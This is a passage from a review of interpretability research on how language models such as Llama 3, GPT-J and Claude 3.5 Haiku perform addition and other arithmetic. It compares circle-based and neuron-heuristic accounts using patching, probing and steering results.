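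Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), many of whom also worked on *Arithmetic in the Wild*, argue for a usable curve in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They averaged Llama 3.1 8B's layer 28 activations for each correct answer and fitted a closed curve through the averages. They also fitted a curve to the model's output probabilities. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. Straight-line distances between the activations matched the outputs less well, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.53.

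They then steered the model from one answer to another. Along the curve, a change from Monday to Thursday passed through Tuesday and Wednesday, while a straight path made the probability jump between days that are not neighbours. They measured how unnatural the outputs became by adding up the outputs' distances from the curve of normal outputs. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the straight path. For months, it was 0.36 and 1.09.

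They also worked backward from a path along the curve of normal outputs, searching for activations that would produce it. The paths they found followed the fitted activation curve more closely than straight lines did.

The two findings are compatible because the experiments changed different layers. Gupta and colleagues also got a smoother response when they steered at layer 28. That close to the output, an activation between those for Tuesday and Wednesday can give some probability to each day. An activation changed at layer 2 still has to pass through most of the network, which turns gradual changes into steps.

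Layer 28 also comes ten layers after the addition, so a smooth curve there does not show that the model finds the answer by rotating around it. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same advantage for letters and people's ages, which do not wrap around.

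## Do collections of simple neurons explain arithmetic instead?

The 28 neurons that add in Llama 3.1 8B each respond to a repeating pattern in the sum. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024; conference version 2025) had already found many such neurons in Llama 3 8B, along with others that respond to a range of numbers or to particular digits. In their account, the model uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single procedure. Each heuristic neuron fires for one simple pattern and slightly raises the scores of all the answers that fit it.

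### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied four models without fine-tuning. Each prompt was a bare problem such as "226 − 68 =", with both numbers between 0 and 300 and an answer that fits in one token. The models differ greatly in how many problems they solve:

| Model | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97% | 96% | 84% | 92% |
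| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 99% | 99% | 73% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 30% | 4% | 27% | 75% |
| GPT-J | 23% | 9% | 46% | 64% |

Division ignores remainders, so about half of the division problems have the answer 0. This makes the two weaker models look better than they are. GPT-J does worse at addition here than in the tests by Kantamneni and Tegmark, who used numbers below 100. Nikankin and colleagues wanted to study successful computations, so they looked for the important parts of each model using only problems it answers correctly.

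They first patched one attention head or MLP layer at a time, using its activity on a second, random problem. Let r be the original answer and r′ the answer to the second problem, and let P and P* be the probabilities before and after the patch. The effect is

½ [ (P*(r′) − P(r′)) / P(r′) + (P(r) − P*(r)) / P*(r) ]

For example, if a patch raises the second answer's probability from 1% to 3% and lowers the original answer's from 90% to 60%, the effect is ½(2 + 0.5) = 1.25.

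In Llama 3 8B, the first MLP layer matters at the two numbers and the operator. A few attention heads then copy information to the equals sign, where MLP layers in the second half of the network produce the answer. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division, but multiplication needs 20. Replacing the activity of all the other heads with its average preserved 90–98% of the model's performance, depending on the operation. A linear probe could read the answer only at the last token, and only from layer 16 on.

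They then patched single neurons in those later layers. Keeping 200 neurons per layer, about 1.5% of the total, preserved most of the performance. This gave a list of 3,200 neurons for each operation. Across pairs of operations, an average of 54% of the neurons on at least one list were on both.

### What the neurons respond to

Nikankin and colleagues plotted a neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to see when it fires. They also applied the logit lens to its output vector to find the numbers whose scores it raises most. The table gives an example of each main kind of neuron from Llama 3 8B.

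| Kind | Neuron | Pattern | Numbers it raises most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 9208 in layer 31 (addition) | The sum is between about 240 and 270 | 254, 255, 253, 256 |
| Residue | 9988 in layer 30 (multiplication) | Either number, and so the product, is a multiple of 13 | 585, 936, 546, 637 |
| Digit pattern | 2919 in layer 31 (addition) | The sum ends in 64 | 164, 163, 464, 363 |
| Equal operands | 8806 in layer 30 (subtraction) | The two numbers are the same | 0, 000, 006, 002 |
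| Several results | 9306 in layer 24 (division) | The answer is 1, 2, 7 or 8 | 8, 446, 770, 7 |

Neurons that depend on only one of the two numbers can't single out the answer. One addition neuron in layer 16 fires when the numbers are small, but the answers it promotes most (922, 169, 322) have no visible connection to small inputs. Nikankin and colleagues think such neurons often supply information to later layers. Some patterns appear as early as the first MLP layer, where one neuron fires for numbers near 17 or 170 and another for numbers that end in 8.

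A program labelled the neurons by pattern. For each possible pattern, it counted the problems that fitted, k in total, and found the k problems on which the neuron was strongest. If at least 60% of these strongest problems fitted the pattern, the neuron got that label. For patterns in the answer, the program measured strength as the neuron's activity multiplied by the score that the neuron's output vector gives to the right answer. A neuron could get several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operation got at least one. The researchers could not recognise a pattern in the others.

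### Six neurons and one sum

Such neurons can pick out an answer together. Suppose six neurons fire for 137 + 118, and each adds one point to every number in its set. The sixth fires by mistake, because its set contains only multiples of 4 and the answer, 255, is not one.

| Set of answers the neuron raises | 255 (right) | 250 | 256 | 265 | 155 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240 to 270 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
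| 250 to 300 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tens digit is 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Multiples of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd numbers | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Multiples of 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **4** | **4** | **4** | **3** |

No other number gets more than four points, so 255 wins despite the mistake. Without the neuron for odd numbers, 255 would tie with 250, 252, 256 and 260. In a real model, hundreds of neurons contribute different amounts, so losing one rarely matters.

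### Removing the neurons

If this account is right, removing all the neurons with one label should mainly affect problems that fit the label. For each label, Nikankin and colleagues tested this on 100 problems that fit and 100 that didn't. Accuracy on the fitting problems fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it fell less on the others. Nikankin and colleagues say the drop was only partial because some neurons don't fire on every problem that fits their label, and because neurons with other labels still support the right answer.

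Their other test started with a single problem. They listed the patterns that fit its numbers and its answer, then removed the neurons that best matched those patterns. Accuracy fell much further than when they removed the same number of neurons whose labels did not fit the problem.

The comparison by label is the better evidence because the label predicts which problems the model will do worse on when the neurons are removed. In the test by problem, many of the removed neurons were labeled because they raised the score of the right answer. Removing them should hurt performance under any account in which MLP neurons write the answer, including the Clock account.

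The bag of heuristics should fail when too few neurons raise the right answer's score or when they raise it too little. To find out which happens, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B solves with 50 that it gets wrong. On average, the failed problems had more neurons whose heuristics fit them, but those neurons raised the right answer's score slightly less in total. This explains little about the errors, because the model gets a problem wrong when another number scores higher, and the comparison leaves out how much the same neurons raised that number's score.

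### Heuristics during training

Nikankin and colleagues also asked whether the heuristics replace some earlier method. They examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 training steps from step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint at which it did arithmetic well, to the final step, 143,000. The share of the final heuristic neurons already in place rose gradually during training. At each checkpoint, neurons that kept their role to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Removing 25 fitting neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint.

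On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that a separate algorithm is unlikely at any stage of training. But they did not analyse the first 16% of training, when the ability emerged. They would therefore have missed an early change in Pythia like the one in Nanda and colleagues' toy network, which memorised its examples before it developed circles. Pythia is also poorly suited to the question, since it gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right at the end of training.

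### How much the labels explain

The 91% figure depends on how easily a neuron can earn a label. The program tried 83 residues for each number and for the answer, along with many ranges and digit patterns, so most neurons had many chances to match one. Broad patterns are much easier to match by chance than rare ones, such as a sum that ends in 64. About half of all sums are even, so a neuron unrelated to parity would already have a 50% overlap with "the sum is even", and a slight bias toward even sums would lift it over the 60% threshold. Labelling neurons that don't matter for arithmetic would show how much of the 91% comes from the method.

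The score for patterns in the answer has a further weakness, because it combines when a neuron fires with which answers it promotes. A neuron could be equally active on every problem and always raise the scores of even numbers. Its activity times the right answer's score would be highest when the sum is even, so it would get the label "the sum is even" without detecting anything about the sum. The activity plots for the published examples do show real patterns, but the automatic labels alone can't distinguish neurons that detect a pattern in the sum from neurons that only promote answers with that pattern.

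Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their categories reflect patterns people can recognise. They also note that models with one token per digit might work differently.

### Symbols, words and code

If heuristic neurons respond to numbers rather than wording, the same neurons should be active when a problem is written in a different format. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this in Llama 3 8B and two smaller Llama models, using symbols, Python code and word problems. Accuracy differed greatly between formats. Llama 3 8B solved 75.4% of the multiplication problems in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% in words.

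The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each format and then looked for ones near the top of all three rankings. The overlap was largest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. They then set all the other neurons in the later layers to their average values, leaving attention and the earlier layers intact. For addition and subtraction, performance stayed close to normal when they kept the shared neurons from the top 100 to 500 in each layer. Removing only the shared neurons severely reduced performance, while removing the same number of random ones had little effect.

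Naganna and colleagues also took problems that the model solved when they were written in code or words but failed when they were written in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. They conclude that failures in one format come from different activity in the same neurons, not from a different set of neurons.

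The transfer shows that these neurons can write the answer in any of the formats, but not why the model failed. In Llama 3 8B, the answer can be read from later layers, so copying activity from a successful run largely supplies the finished answer. The failure could have occurred earlier, for instance if attention did not bring both numbers to the last token.

Naganna and colleagues also used Nikankin and colleagues' program to label the shared neurons, and grouped the labels into families such as "range of the sum". The table shows how often a neuron in Llama 3 8B got exactly the same families in all three formats.

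| Operation | Same families | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 53.9% | 5.2% |
| Subtraction | 23.5% | 0.9% |
| Multiplication | 20.1% | 2.4% |
| Division | 24.8% | 2.1% |

Agreement is far above chance, so the labels capture something stable. Still, outside addition, at least three in four neurons changed families in some way. Families are also loose categories, since a neuron for sums from 100 to 150 belongs to the same family as one for sums from 200 to 250. In multiplication, all 733 shared neurons got a label, which again suggests that neurons get labels easily. Two formats shared an average of 76% of a neuron's families in multiplication, but even shuffled labels gave 57%.

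### Shortcuts in multiplication

Deng, Li and colleagues (2024; journal version 2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* from what models get right and wrong, without examining neurons. They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B to multiply numbers of three to five digits, written one digit per token. The models got the first and last digits of the product right more than 95% of the time, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10% on the harder problems.

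Deng and colleagues attribute this to the number of input digits a model needs to predict each output digit. In 27 × 38, the last digit depends only on 7 × 8 = 56, so a rule that uses two digits is always right. The first digit is harder to get exactly right but easy to approximate. For 93 × 47, the leading digits give 90 × 40 = 3,600, while the product is 4,371. Middle digits depend on many products and carries. The researchers argue that models learn the rules with the fewest input digits first and more complicated ones later.

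A noisy version of long multiplication could produce the same accuracy pattern, so we can't use accuracy by position to distinguish shortcuts from an algorithm. In long multiplication too, the last digit needs one product, the middle digits need the most, and a small error in the middle rarely reaches the first digit.

A more specific test used partial products. Long multiplication splits 12 × 34 into 12 × 30 and 12 × 4, and other methods split it differently. After training on two-digit multiplication, the models got better at the partial products of three different methods, by 10 to 18 percentage points. If they had learned one method, only its own partial products should have improved. Training on partial products first lowered later accuracy on multiplication, by 6 to 20 points in Gemma and by less than 4 in Llama.

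This is evidence that the models don't follow the steps of a school method when they answer immediately. They can follow a method when they write out its steps. In the same study, accuracy rose from 73% with no written steps to 98% with an ancient Egyptian method, which builds the product by repeated doubling. Deng and colleagues interpret the written doublings and additions as a series of easier shortcuts, but such a sequence is also an algorithm.

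### When does a set of rules become an algorithm?

Nikankin and colleagues place their account between memorisation and an algorithm, by which they mean something like the column addition taught at school. The model has not memorised the answers, because there are 90,601 sums of two numbers from 0 to 300 and each of the 3,200 neurons responds to many of them. They don't call its method an algorithm either, because the rules are unrelated, apply in no particular order and sometimes fail.

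Wrong answers are weak evidence that a model isn't using an algorithm. The Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues follows a definite procedure, but it got most sums wrong when it had only one circle. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B gets 97–99% on three of the four operations and has heuristic neurons like those in the smaller model. This counts against their suggestion that better arithmetic may need fundamental changes to training or architecture.

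It is harder to judge whether the rules are unrelated. A single neuron that fires only when the sum ends in 5 is a heuristic, but a full set of such neurons could be part of a complete method for finding the sum. Suppose a model has one neuron for each of the ten possible last digits and another for each of the ranges 0–9, 10–19, 20–29 and so on. Every sum then fits one neuron of each kind, and no other number fits the same two. If all the neurons fire correctly, together they determine the sum. Researchers could measure how close a model comes to this by checking whether its neurons cover every last digit and range equally well. Some of Llama's neurons miss problems that fit their rules, so its coverage has gaps.

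The labels also don't explain how the network adds. A neuron for sums that end in 5 has to fire for 137 + 118 and 132 + 123 but not for 137 + 117, so the network must combine the last digits of the two numbers, which is a large part of adding them. Among the addition neurons that Naganna and colleagues studied in Llama 3 8B, labels for the sum were much more common than labels for one of the numbers. With symbols, 596 labels concerned a residue of the sum, compared with 17 for a residue of a single number. Some of these labels may be artifacts of the scoring method. For the rest, an explanation has to show how the neuron gets its input, and the labels don't show whether the network computes that input by adding angles.

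Some evidence suggests that the rules are organised by digit. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched Llama 3 8B for neurons whose activity depends mainly on the units, tens or hundreds of a sum without carries. They then swapped one group's activity between two problems. For example, putting the units neurons' activity from 261 + 512 = 773 into 347 + 231 = 578 should give 573. The model gave the intended answer in 51% of cases for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds.

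Baeumel and colleagues plotted the top 20 neurons in each group and layer. Many had patterns like those in the bag of heuristics, and the patterns usually fit the group. For example, a neuron for even sums was in the units group, and one for sums from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. The researchers suggest that heuristic neurons may be parts of a digit-by-digit method. However, the plots are only a small, informal check, and the groups are much less selective than the lists of Nikankin and colleagues. For addition, an average of 60% of the neurons in each layer belonged to one of the three groups.

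A loose definition of "heuristic" would make the dispute impossible to settle. The forum post *maybe a bag of heuristics is all there is* defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from data. Its author concedes that almost any computation can be broken into such functions. One commenter replied that the idea needs limits before it can predict anything, such as a cap on how many other heuristics each one can depend on.

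Another commenter proposed a test using ciphers that shift each letter by a fixed number of places. Separate learned rules should work best on the most common cipher, which shifts letters by 13, while a general method should work best on the simplest, which shifts them by one. GPT-4 reportedly did well on both. The post's author replied that a heuristic for moving one letter forward, repeated a limited number of times, would also do well on short shifts. If so, accuracy alone can't show which explanation is right, and researchers would have to check whether the network contains such a repeated step.

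## Can the neuron account and the circle account both be true?

To answer 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimates the size of the sum along one path and finds its last digit along another. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which makes the model, traced both paths in *Circuit Tracing*. On the size path, features for "about 36" and "about 60" lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". On the digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 lead to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, these give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

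This result fits both accounts of addition. The model combines simple rules, as in the bag of heuristics, but the rules concern size and the remainder modulo 10, which a helix also encodes.

### How the researchers drew the graph

Single neurons in a language model often respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of Haiku's MLP layers. The transcoder's units are the features. The largest version has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and all later ones.

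To study one prompt, the researchers fix the attention weights at the values they take on that prompt and add a correction wherever the transcoder's output differs from Haiku's. The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, the tokens and the corrections. An attribution graph shows each contribution as an arrow. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so they keep only the most influential parts of the graph and group similar features by hand.

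The corrections make the final answer match Haiku's exactly, but they don't guarantee that Haiku reaches it the same way. The graph also leaves out why each attention head attends where it does. The researchers checked the paths by reversing the sign of one group of features at a time in Haiku itself.

Reversing the features for "ends in 6" weakened the whole digit path but barely affected the size path, and Haiku answered 98. Reversing the features for approximate size did the opposite. Reversing the features that combine 6 and 9 spread the answers over a range of about five numbers, as expected if only the size estimate remains.

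Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the answer 98, which looks as if Haiku had added 9 to itself. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but it gave 91. The experiment is good evidence for two separable paths, but it does not show what the digit path computes when an input is missing.

### The lookup features outside written sums

The features that combine 6 and 9 work like an entry in an addition table, and the researchers call them lookup features. One also fires in text with no written sum. In a table of astronomical measurements, it fires where an observation that starts at minute 6 and lasts about 39 minutes should end at minute 45.

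The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also fires in citations. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When the Anthropic team replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku's prediction for the year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is stronger evidence than the answer of 98, because the researchers substituted a specific digit pair and got the last digit of its sum.

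When prompted to explain how it got 95, Haiku generated a description of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The graph for its answer shows the same two paths as before and no carrying step. Haiku probably learned to describe addition from written explanations, separately from learning to add, so its description is poor evidence for either account.

### Why a lookup step comes first

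A transcoder feature can't detect a sum in one step. Its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, and it fires if the total is high enough. Suppose it fires for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The sums 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions in different pairs, so their two inputs add up to the same total as before, and at least one of them must also make the feature fire. A feature for "the sum is 5" therefore depends on earlier features that respond to narrower sets of pairs.

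The limit also applies to ordinary neurons, but not to gated ones like Llama's, which multiply two signals. Suppose the first signal is 1 for 1 + 4, 1 for 2 + 3, 2 for 1 + 3 and 0 for 2 + 4, and the second is 1, 1, 0 and 2 for the same sums. Each signal obeys the rule, but their products are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the product is nonzero only for the two sums that equal 5. If Haiku's neurons are gated, the lookup step may partly reflect the design of the transcoder.

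### Five neurons that make a circle

A neuron that fires for one residue can also be part of a circle, although *Addition in Four Movements* sorts earlier research into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic camp. For example, five neurons could respond to a sum's remainder modulo 5, with each firing most strongly for its own residue r and pushing the residual stream toward the angle 72° × r. Each neuron's activity would be the cosine of the angle between r's position on the circle and the sum's, with negative values set to zero.

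For 17 + 25 = 42, the remainder is 2, which belongs at 144°:

| Neuron's residue | Direction of its output | Activity for 42 | Contribution (cosine, sine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.10, 0.29 |
| 2 | 144° | 1 | −0.81, 0.59 |
| 3 | 216° | 0.31 | −0.25, −0.18 |
| 4 | 288° | 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Total** | **144°** | | **−0.96, 0.70** |

A researcher who examined only the neuron for residue 2 would label it a heuristic for sums that end in 2 or 7, but would find a point on a circle by examining the total.

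The neurons could also be stricter and fire only for their own residue. The total would then be (−0.81, 0.59), again at 144°. Over the sums s = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the strict neuron for residue 2 has the activity 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, repeating every five sums. That pattern is itself made of waves:

⅕ [1 + 2cos(72°(s − 2)) + 2cos(144°(s − 2))]

The waves have periods 5 and 2.5, both of which Zhou and colleagues found in GPT-2-XL's answer scores.

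Both accounts can be true of a model's output. They still differ about the step before it, where the neurons could get the residue of the sum either by combining angles or from a learned table of digit pairs. The 28 addition neurons in Llama 3.1 8B are an example of the output step. They form groups by period, and *Arithmetic in the Wild* found that different groups write in perpendicular directions, so one circle does not interfere with another.

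Some features in Haiku fit the circle account poorly. Ameisen and colleagues found important features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 9, and say that Fourier terms can't describe them. Strictly, a Fourier transform can describe any list of values, but it would need many waves to reproduce a pattern as irregular as the numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999). A helix, which has only a few periods, will miss it.

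Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, treat Haiku's two paths as complementary parts of one "coalitional computation" and describe Llama's circles similarly. This description is reasonable for both models, but it applies whether the residues come from angles or from a table.

### The same question in toy networks

Even a toy network that runs a known algorithm looks like a set of crude rules when viewed one neuron at a time. Yip and colleagues studied this in Pizza networks for addition modulo 59. Most of the 512 neurons respond mainly to one frequency, and each has its own phase φ, which sets where its wave peaks. The neuron then raises and lowers the scores of candidate answers c in a wave with phase 2φ.

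If many neurons share a frequency and their phases cover the circle, adding up their effects approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a+b−c))

Here w is the frequency times 2π/59. The right-hand side is the score that peaks at the correct answer, multiplied by Pizza's factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. Each neuron supplies one thin rectangle of the area under the curve. Rectangles computed from the trained network's weights summed to within 3–5% of the integral on average.

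A single neuron in this network mostly just fires when the midpoint of a and b lies in one half of the circle. That rule alone is nearly useless for addition. The network counts as running an algorithm because the neurons' rules combine to perform addition.

McCracken and colleagues describe the neurons by the sets of numbers they respond to. Modulo 66, a neuron with frequency 11 responds identically to numbers that differ by 6. It fires most strongly for multiples of 6 and half as strongly for the numbers next to them. Modulo 67, which is prime, there are no such exact classes. But on the frequency-11 circle, 6 is only 5.4° from 0 and 12 is 10.7° from it, so the neuron responds to all three almost equally.

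They call such a set an approximate coset, and they proved that a first-layer neuron fires only on an approximate coset if its input is a single wave in each number. The networks they trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that give exact classes, so networks seem to use approximate ones when exact ones are unavailable.

The definition is broad enough to include many heuristics found in language models. "The sum is a multiple of 5" is an exact coset. At frequency 1, neighbours on the circle are consecutive numbers, so "the sum is between 240 and 270" is an approximate coset. Because the definition covers both ranges and residues, it can unify the two accounts but can't be used to decide between them.

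### Do the neurons cover every case?

If neurons work together as a circle, they should cover all residues about equally well, while separate rules could have ten neurons for one residue and none for another. Researchers could test this by adding up the outputs of all neurons with one period, as in the table for 42, and repeating the sum for every pair of numbers. If the neurons form a circle, the total should always have roughly the right angle and a similar length.

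The results so far are mixed. Llama's combined outputs pointed in roughly the right direction for "four hours after 18:00", but the two parity neurons in *Arithmetic in the Wild* don't cover every case. One fires for an even number plus an odd one, and the other only for two even numbers, so neither fires for two odd numbers. This need not cause errors, because the "odd" neuron's inactivity could be enough to favour an even answer.

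Toy networks seem not to need evenly spaced phases. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output. They called the phases roughly uniform in 54 of those 100, because the average gap between neighbouring phases was larger than the standard deviation of the gaps. This test is lenient, since the gaps between randomly scattered phases have a standard deviation about equal to their average. In their main network, the average gap was 0.054 radians and the standard deviation was 0.049, so the phases were only slightly more evenly spaced than random ones.

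A gap of 0.054 means there are more than 100 neurons on one circle, enough for random scatter to average out. Llama's 28 neurons are split across six periods, an average of fewer than five per period, so spacing should matter much more in Llama.

*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) found that fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B had cleaner decimal circles than the original. Repeating the coverage test before and after fine-tuning would show whether the gaps in the neurons' coverage also close as the circles become cleaner.

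### Do errors follow angles or missing rules?

Silencing one neuron should have different effects under the two accounts. Suppose we silence the neuron for residue 3 in the example above. With overlapping neurons, the total for 42 turns from 144° to 129°, toward residue 1, but is still closest to residue 2. With strict neurons, the total for 42 does not change.

If we silence the neuron for residue 2 instead, the overlapping neurons still point to 144°, but their total shrinks from 1.19 to 0.19. The strict neurons give no signal. In a language model, researchers could silence one neuron at a time, use its output direction to predict how each sum's angle will move, and compare the predictions with the model's mistakes.

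Existing results don't distinguish between the two accounts. When Nikankin and colleagues removed neurons with one label, accuracy fell most on problems that fit the label, but this would also happen if the neurons overlapped, since each would still be most active for its own residue. GPT-J's frequent errors of exactly 10 don't help either, because they leave the last digit correct. Errors in the last digit would be more useful. Noise on the circle of period 10 should mostly shift the last digit by one, turning a 2 into a 1 or a 3, while a missing table entry should cause errors for one pair of digits, such as 6 and 9, whatever the tens are.

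Yip and colleagues found that their Pizza network largely corrects Pizza's weakness on pairs that lie opposite each other on a circle, so looking for that weakness is an unreliable shortcut. Most neurons carry a second, smaller wave at twice their main frequency, and its contribution contains the factor −cos(w(a−b)). This factor is 1 for opposite numbers, so the second wave supports the right answer where the main one disappears.

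As a result, the Clock formula explained 98% of the variance in the network's scores and the Pizza formula only 86%, even though the main waves follow Pizza. A language model that did as well on opposite pairs as on other pairs could therefore still be using Pizza.

### Does the model add pairs it has never seen?

A correct answer to a new sum doesn't rule out a lookup table. A table of last digits has only 100 entries, or 55 if order doesn't matter, and a model that stored them all could find the last digit of any sum. A test that can rule one out has to withhold a whole entry from training, such as every sum in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. A model that adds angles should still get 36 + 59 right, because it has learned the angles for 6 and 9 from other sums and ordinary text. A model with a lookup table should get the last digit wrong.

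Toy networks pass a test of this kind. The modulo-113 network of Nanda and colleagues correctly answered nearly all the pairs left out of its training data. It could not have relied on a smaller table of digits, because it received each number as a single token and 113 is prime.

The closest result for pretrained models comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, who fitted a helix to GPT-J's representations of some numbers and successfully patched it in for others. Those other numbers were held out only from the fit. GPT-J could have learned all the numbers, and sums containing them, during training, so the result leaves open how it adds.

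A decisive version would need a model pretrained on text in which the withheld digit pairs never appear in a sum, even an implicit one like those in the journal dates that activate Haiku's lookup feature. Filtering the text that thoroughly would be hard. It would be easier to start by fine-tuning a small model that can't yet add, with one digit pair left out.

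## Does the finding hold for longer numbers, other operations and other models?

Most of the evidence on addition comes from Llama 3 and GPT-J, tested on sums whose numbers and answers each fit in one token. Longer sums also require carrying from one token to the next. Periodic features also appear in newer models and in other operations, but in Gemma 4 12B (2026), the newest model in which researchers have tested them, changing these features rarely produces the intended answer.

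### One token or several

Researchers often choose models by their tokenizers. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), for example, limits its arithmetic experiments to Llama 3.1 8B because Qwen2.5 7B splits most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens.

Tokenization also changes the task. Llama 3 8B writes the answer to 347 + 231 as the single token 578, so it must compute all three digits at once. Gemma 2 9B writes 5, then 7, then 8, and can leave the later digits for later steps. Carries make this harder because they move from right to left, while the model writes from left to right.

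Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, proposed that models look only one column ahead to predict a carry. In 147 + 293, the tens add up to 13, so there is a carry into the hundreds whatever the units are. In 147 + 255, the tens add up to 9, so the carry depends on the units. Here the units add up to 12, which brings the tens to 10 and produces a carry into the hundreds. A model that uses only the tens can't determine whether the answer starts with 3 or 4.

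This was tested on Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B (2024), which both write numbers one digit at a time. While the models were producing the hundreds digit, linear probes predicted the units digit of the answer with less than 24% accuracy at every layer, where chance is about 10%. The probes predicted the tens digit more accurately. The models' errors in the first digit were also concentrated in sums whose tens digits add up to 9.

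By their calculation, one column of lookahead would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the measured 94.6–98.0%. But this assumes all 19 possible column totals are equally common. With random digits, the total is 9 in one sum out of ten, so guessing half of those correctly gives only 95% overall. Gemma 7B got 97–98% right, so it probably also uses some information about the units.

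Carries are also the weak point in Qwen3-4B when it adds three ten-digit numbers. Wen and colleagues used one probe to read a column's own total and another to read the carry. Combining the two readings gave the right digit 86.7% of the time. Accuracy rose to 96.0% when they supplied the true carry, but only to 90.5% when they supplied the true column total.

The wave code also extends to numbers that span several tokens. Štefánik and colleagues applied their sinusoidal probe to the last token and recovered the token just before it with 99% accuracy, though accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens. Fu and colleagues found that splitting sums across tokens can even encourage circles to form in models trained from scratch.

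Tokenization affects arithmetic in much larger models too. GPT-5 (2025) splits a long number into groups of three digits from the left, so the last token holds only one or two digits unless the number's length is a multiple of three. Bie and colleagues found that GPT-5 adds numbers more accurately when their length is a multiple of three.

### Separate digits inside one token

Llama 3 8B receives 347 as one token but still seems to process its digits separately. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel and colleagues also tested their neuron groups for the units, tens and hundreds digits on subtraction and in two other models. The table shows how often swapping one group's activity between two problems changed only the intended digit.

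| Model | Operation | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Addition | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | Subtraction | 49% | 19.5% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | Addition | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | Subtraction | 20.5% | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Addition | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | Subtraction | 64% | 53% | 54.5% |

In both Llama models, the tens digit was the hardest to change. Periodic features that depend on the tens and units together could explain this, because no group of neurons for the tens alone could control them. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found such features in Llama 3.1 8B, with periods 20, 50 and 100. No one has tested this explanation, and OLMo 2 does not show the same pattern.

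None of these sums involved a carry. In a separate test, Baeumel and colleagues took the units neurons' activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and put it into 347 + 231 = 578. If the units group also sent the carry, the answer should become 582. Across 200 such pairs, answers without the carry, like 572, gained much more probability than answers with it. Some other part of the model must therefore handle carries, but the researchers did not locate it.

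The results look different for Gemma 2 9B because it writes numbers one digit at a time. Just before it wrote the first digit, the hundreds group covered 70–90% of the neurons in each later layer. The tens group was large for only a few layers, and there was no units group. This fits a model that looks one column ahead.

### Adding three numbers

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least computation that Llama 3 8B needs to add three numbers from 0 to 100. They first made the early layers "wait". At the token 42, for example, they replaced the activation with its average over many prompts that have 42 in that place but different numbers elsewhere. The average keeps the information about 42 and removes the information about the other numbers. In the later layers, they blocked most of the attention between tokens. The model still worked with this division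 of labour:

| Layers | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0–14 | Each token processes its own number without information about the others |
| 15–16 | Attention heads copy the three numbers to the last token |
| 17–31 | The last token computes the answer alone |

This reduced model, called All-for-One, solved 99.5% of the problems that the full model solves. Five of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16 were enough for 95.5% accuracy, and three of the important heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers. The model therefore does not need to add the first two numbers at an earlier token and store the result. The experiment does not show how the last token combines the three numbers, so it is compatible with both circles and heuristics.

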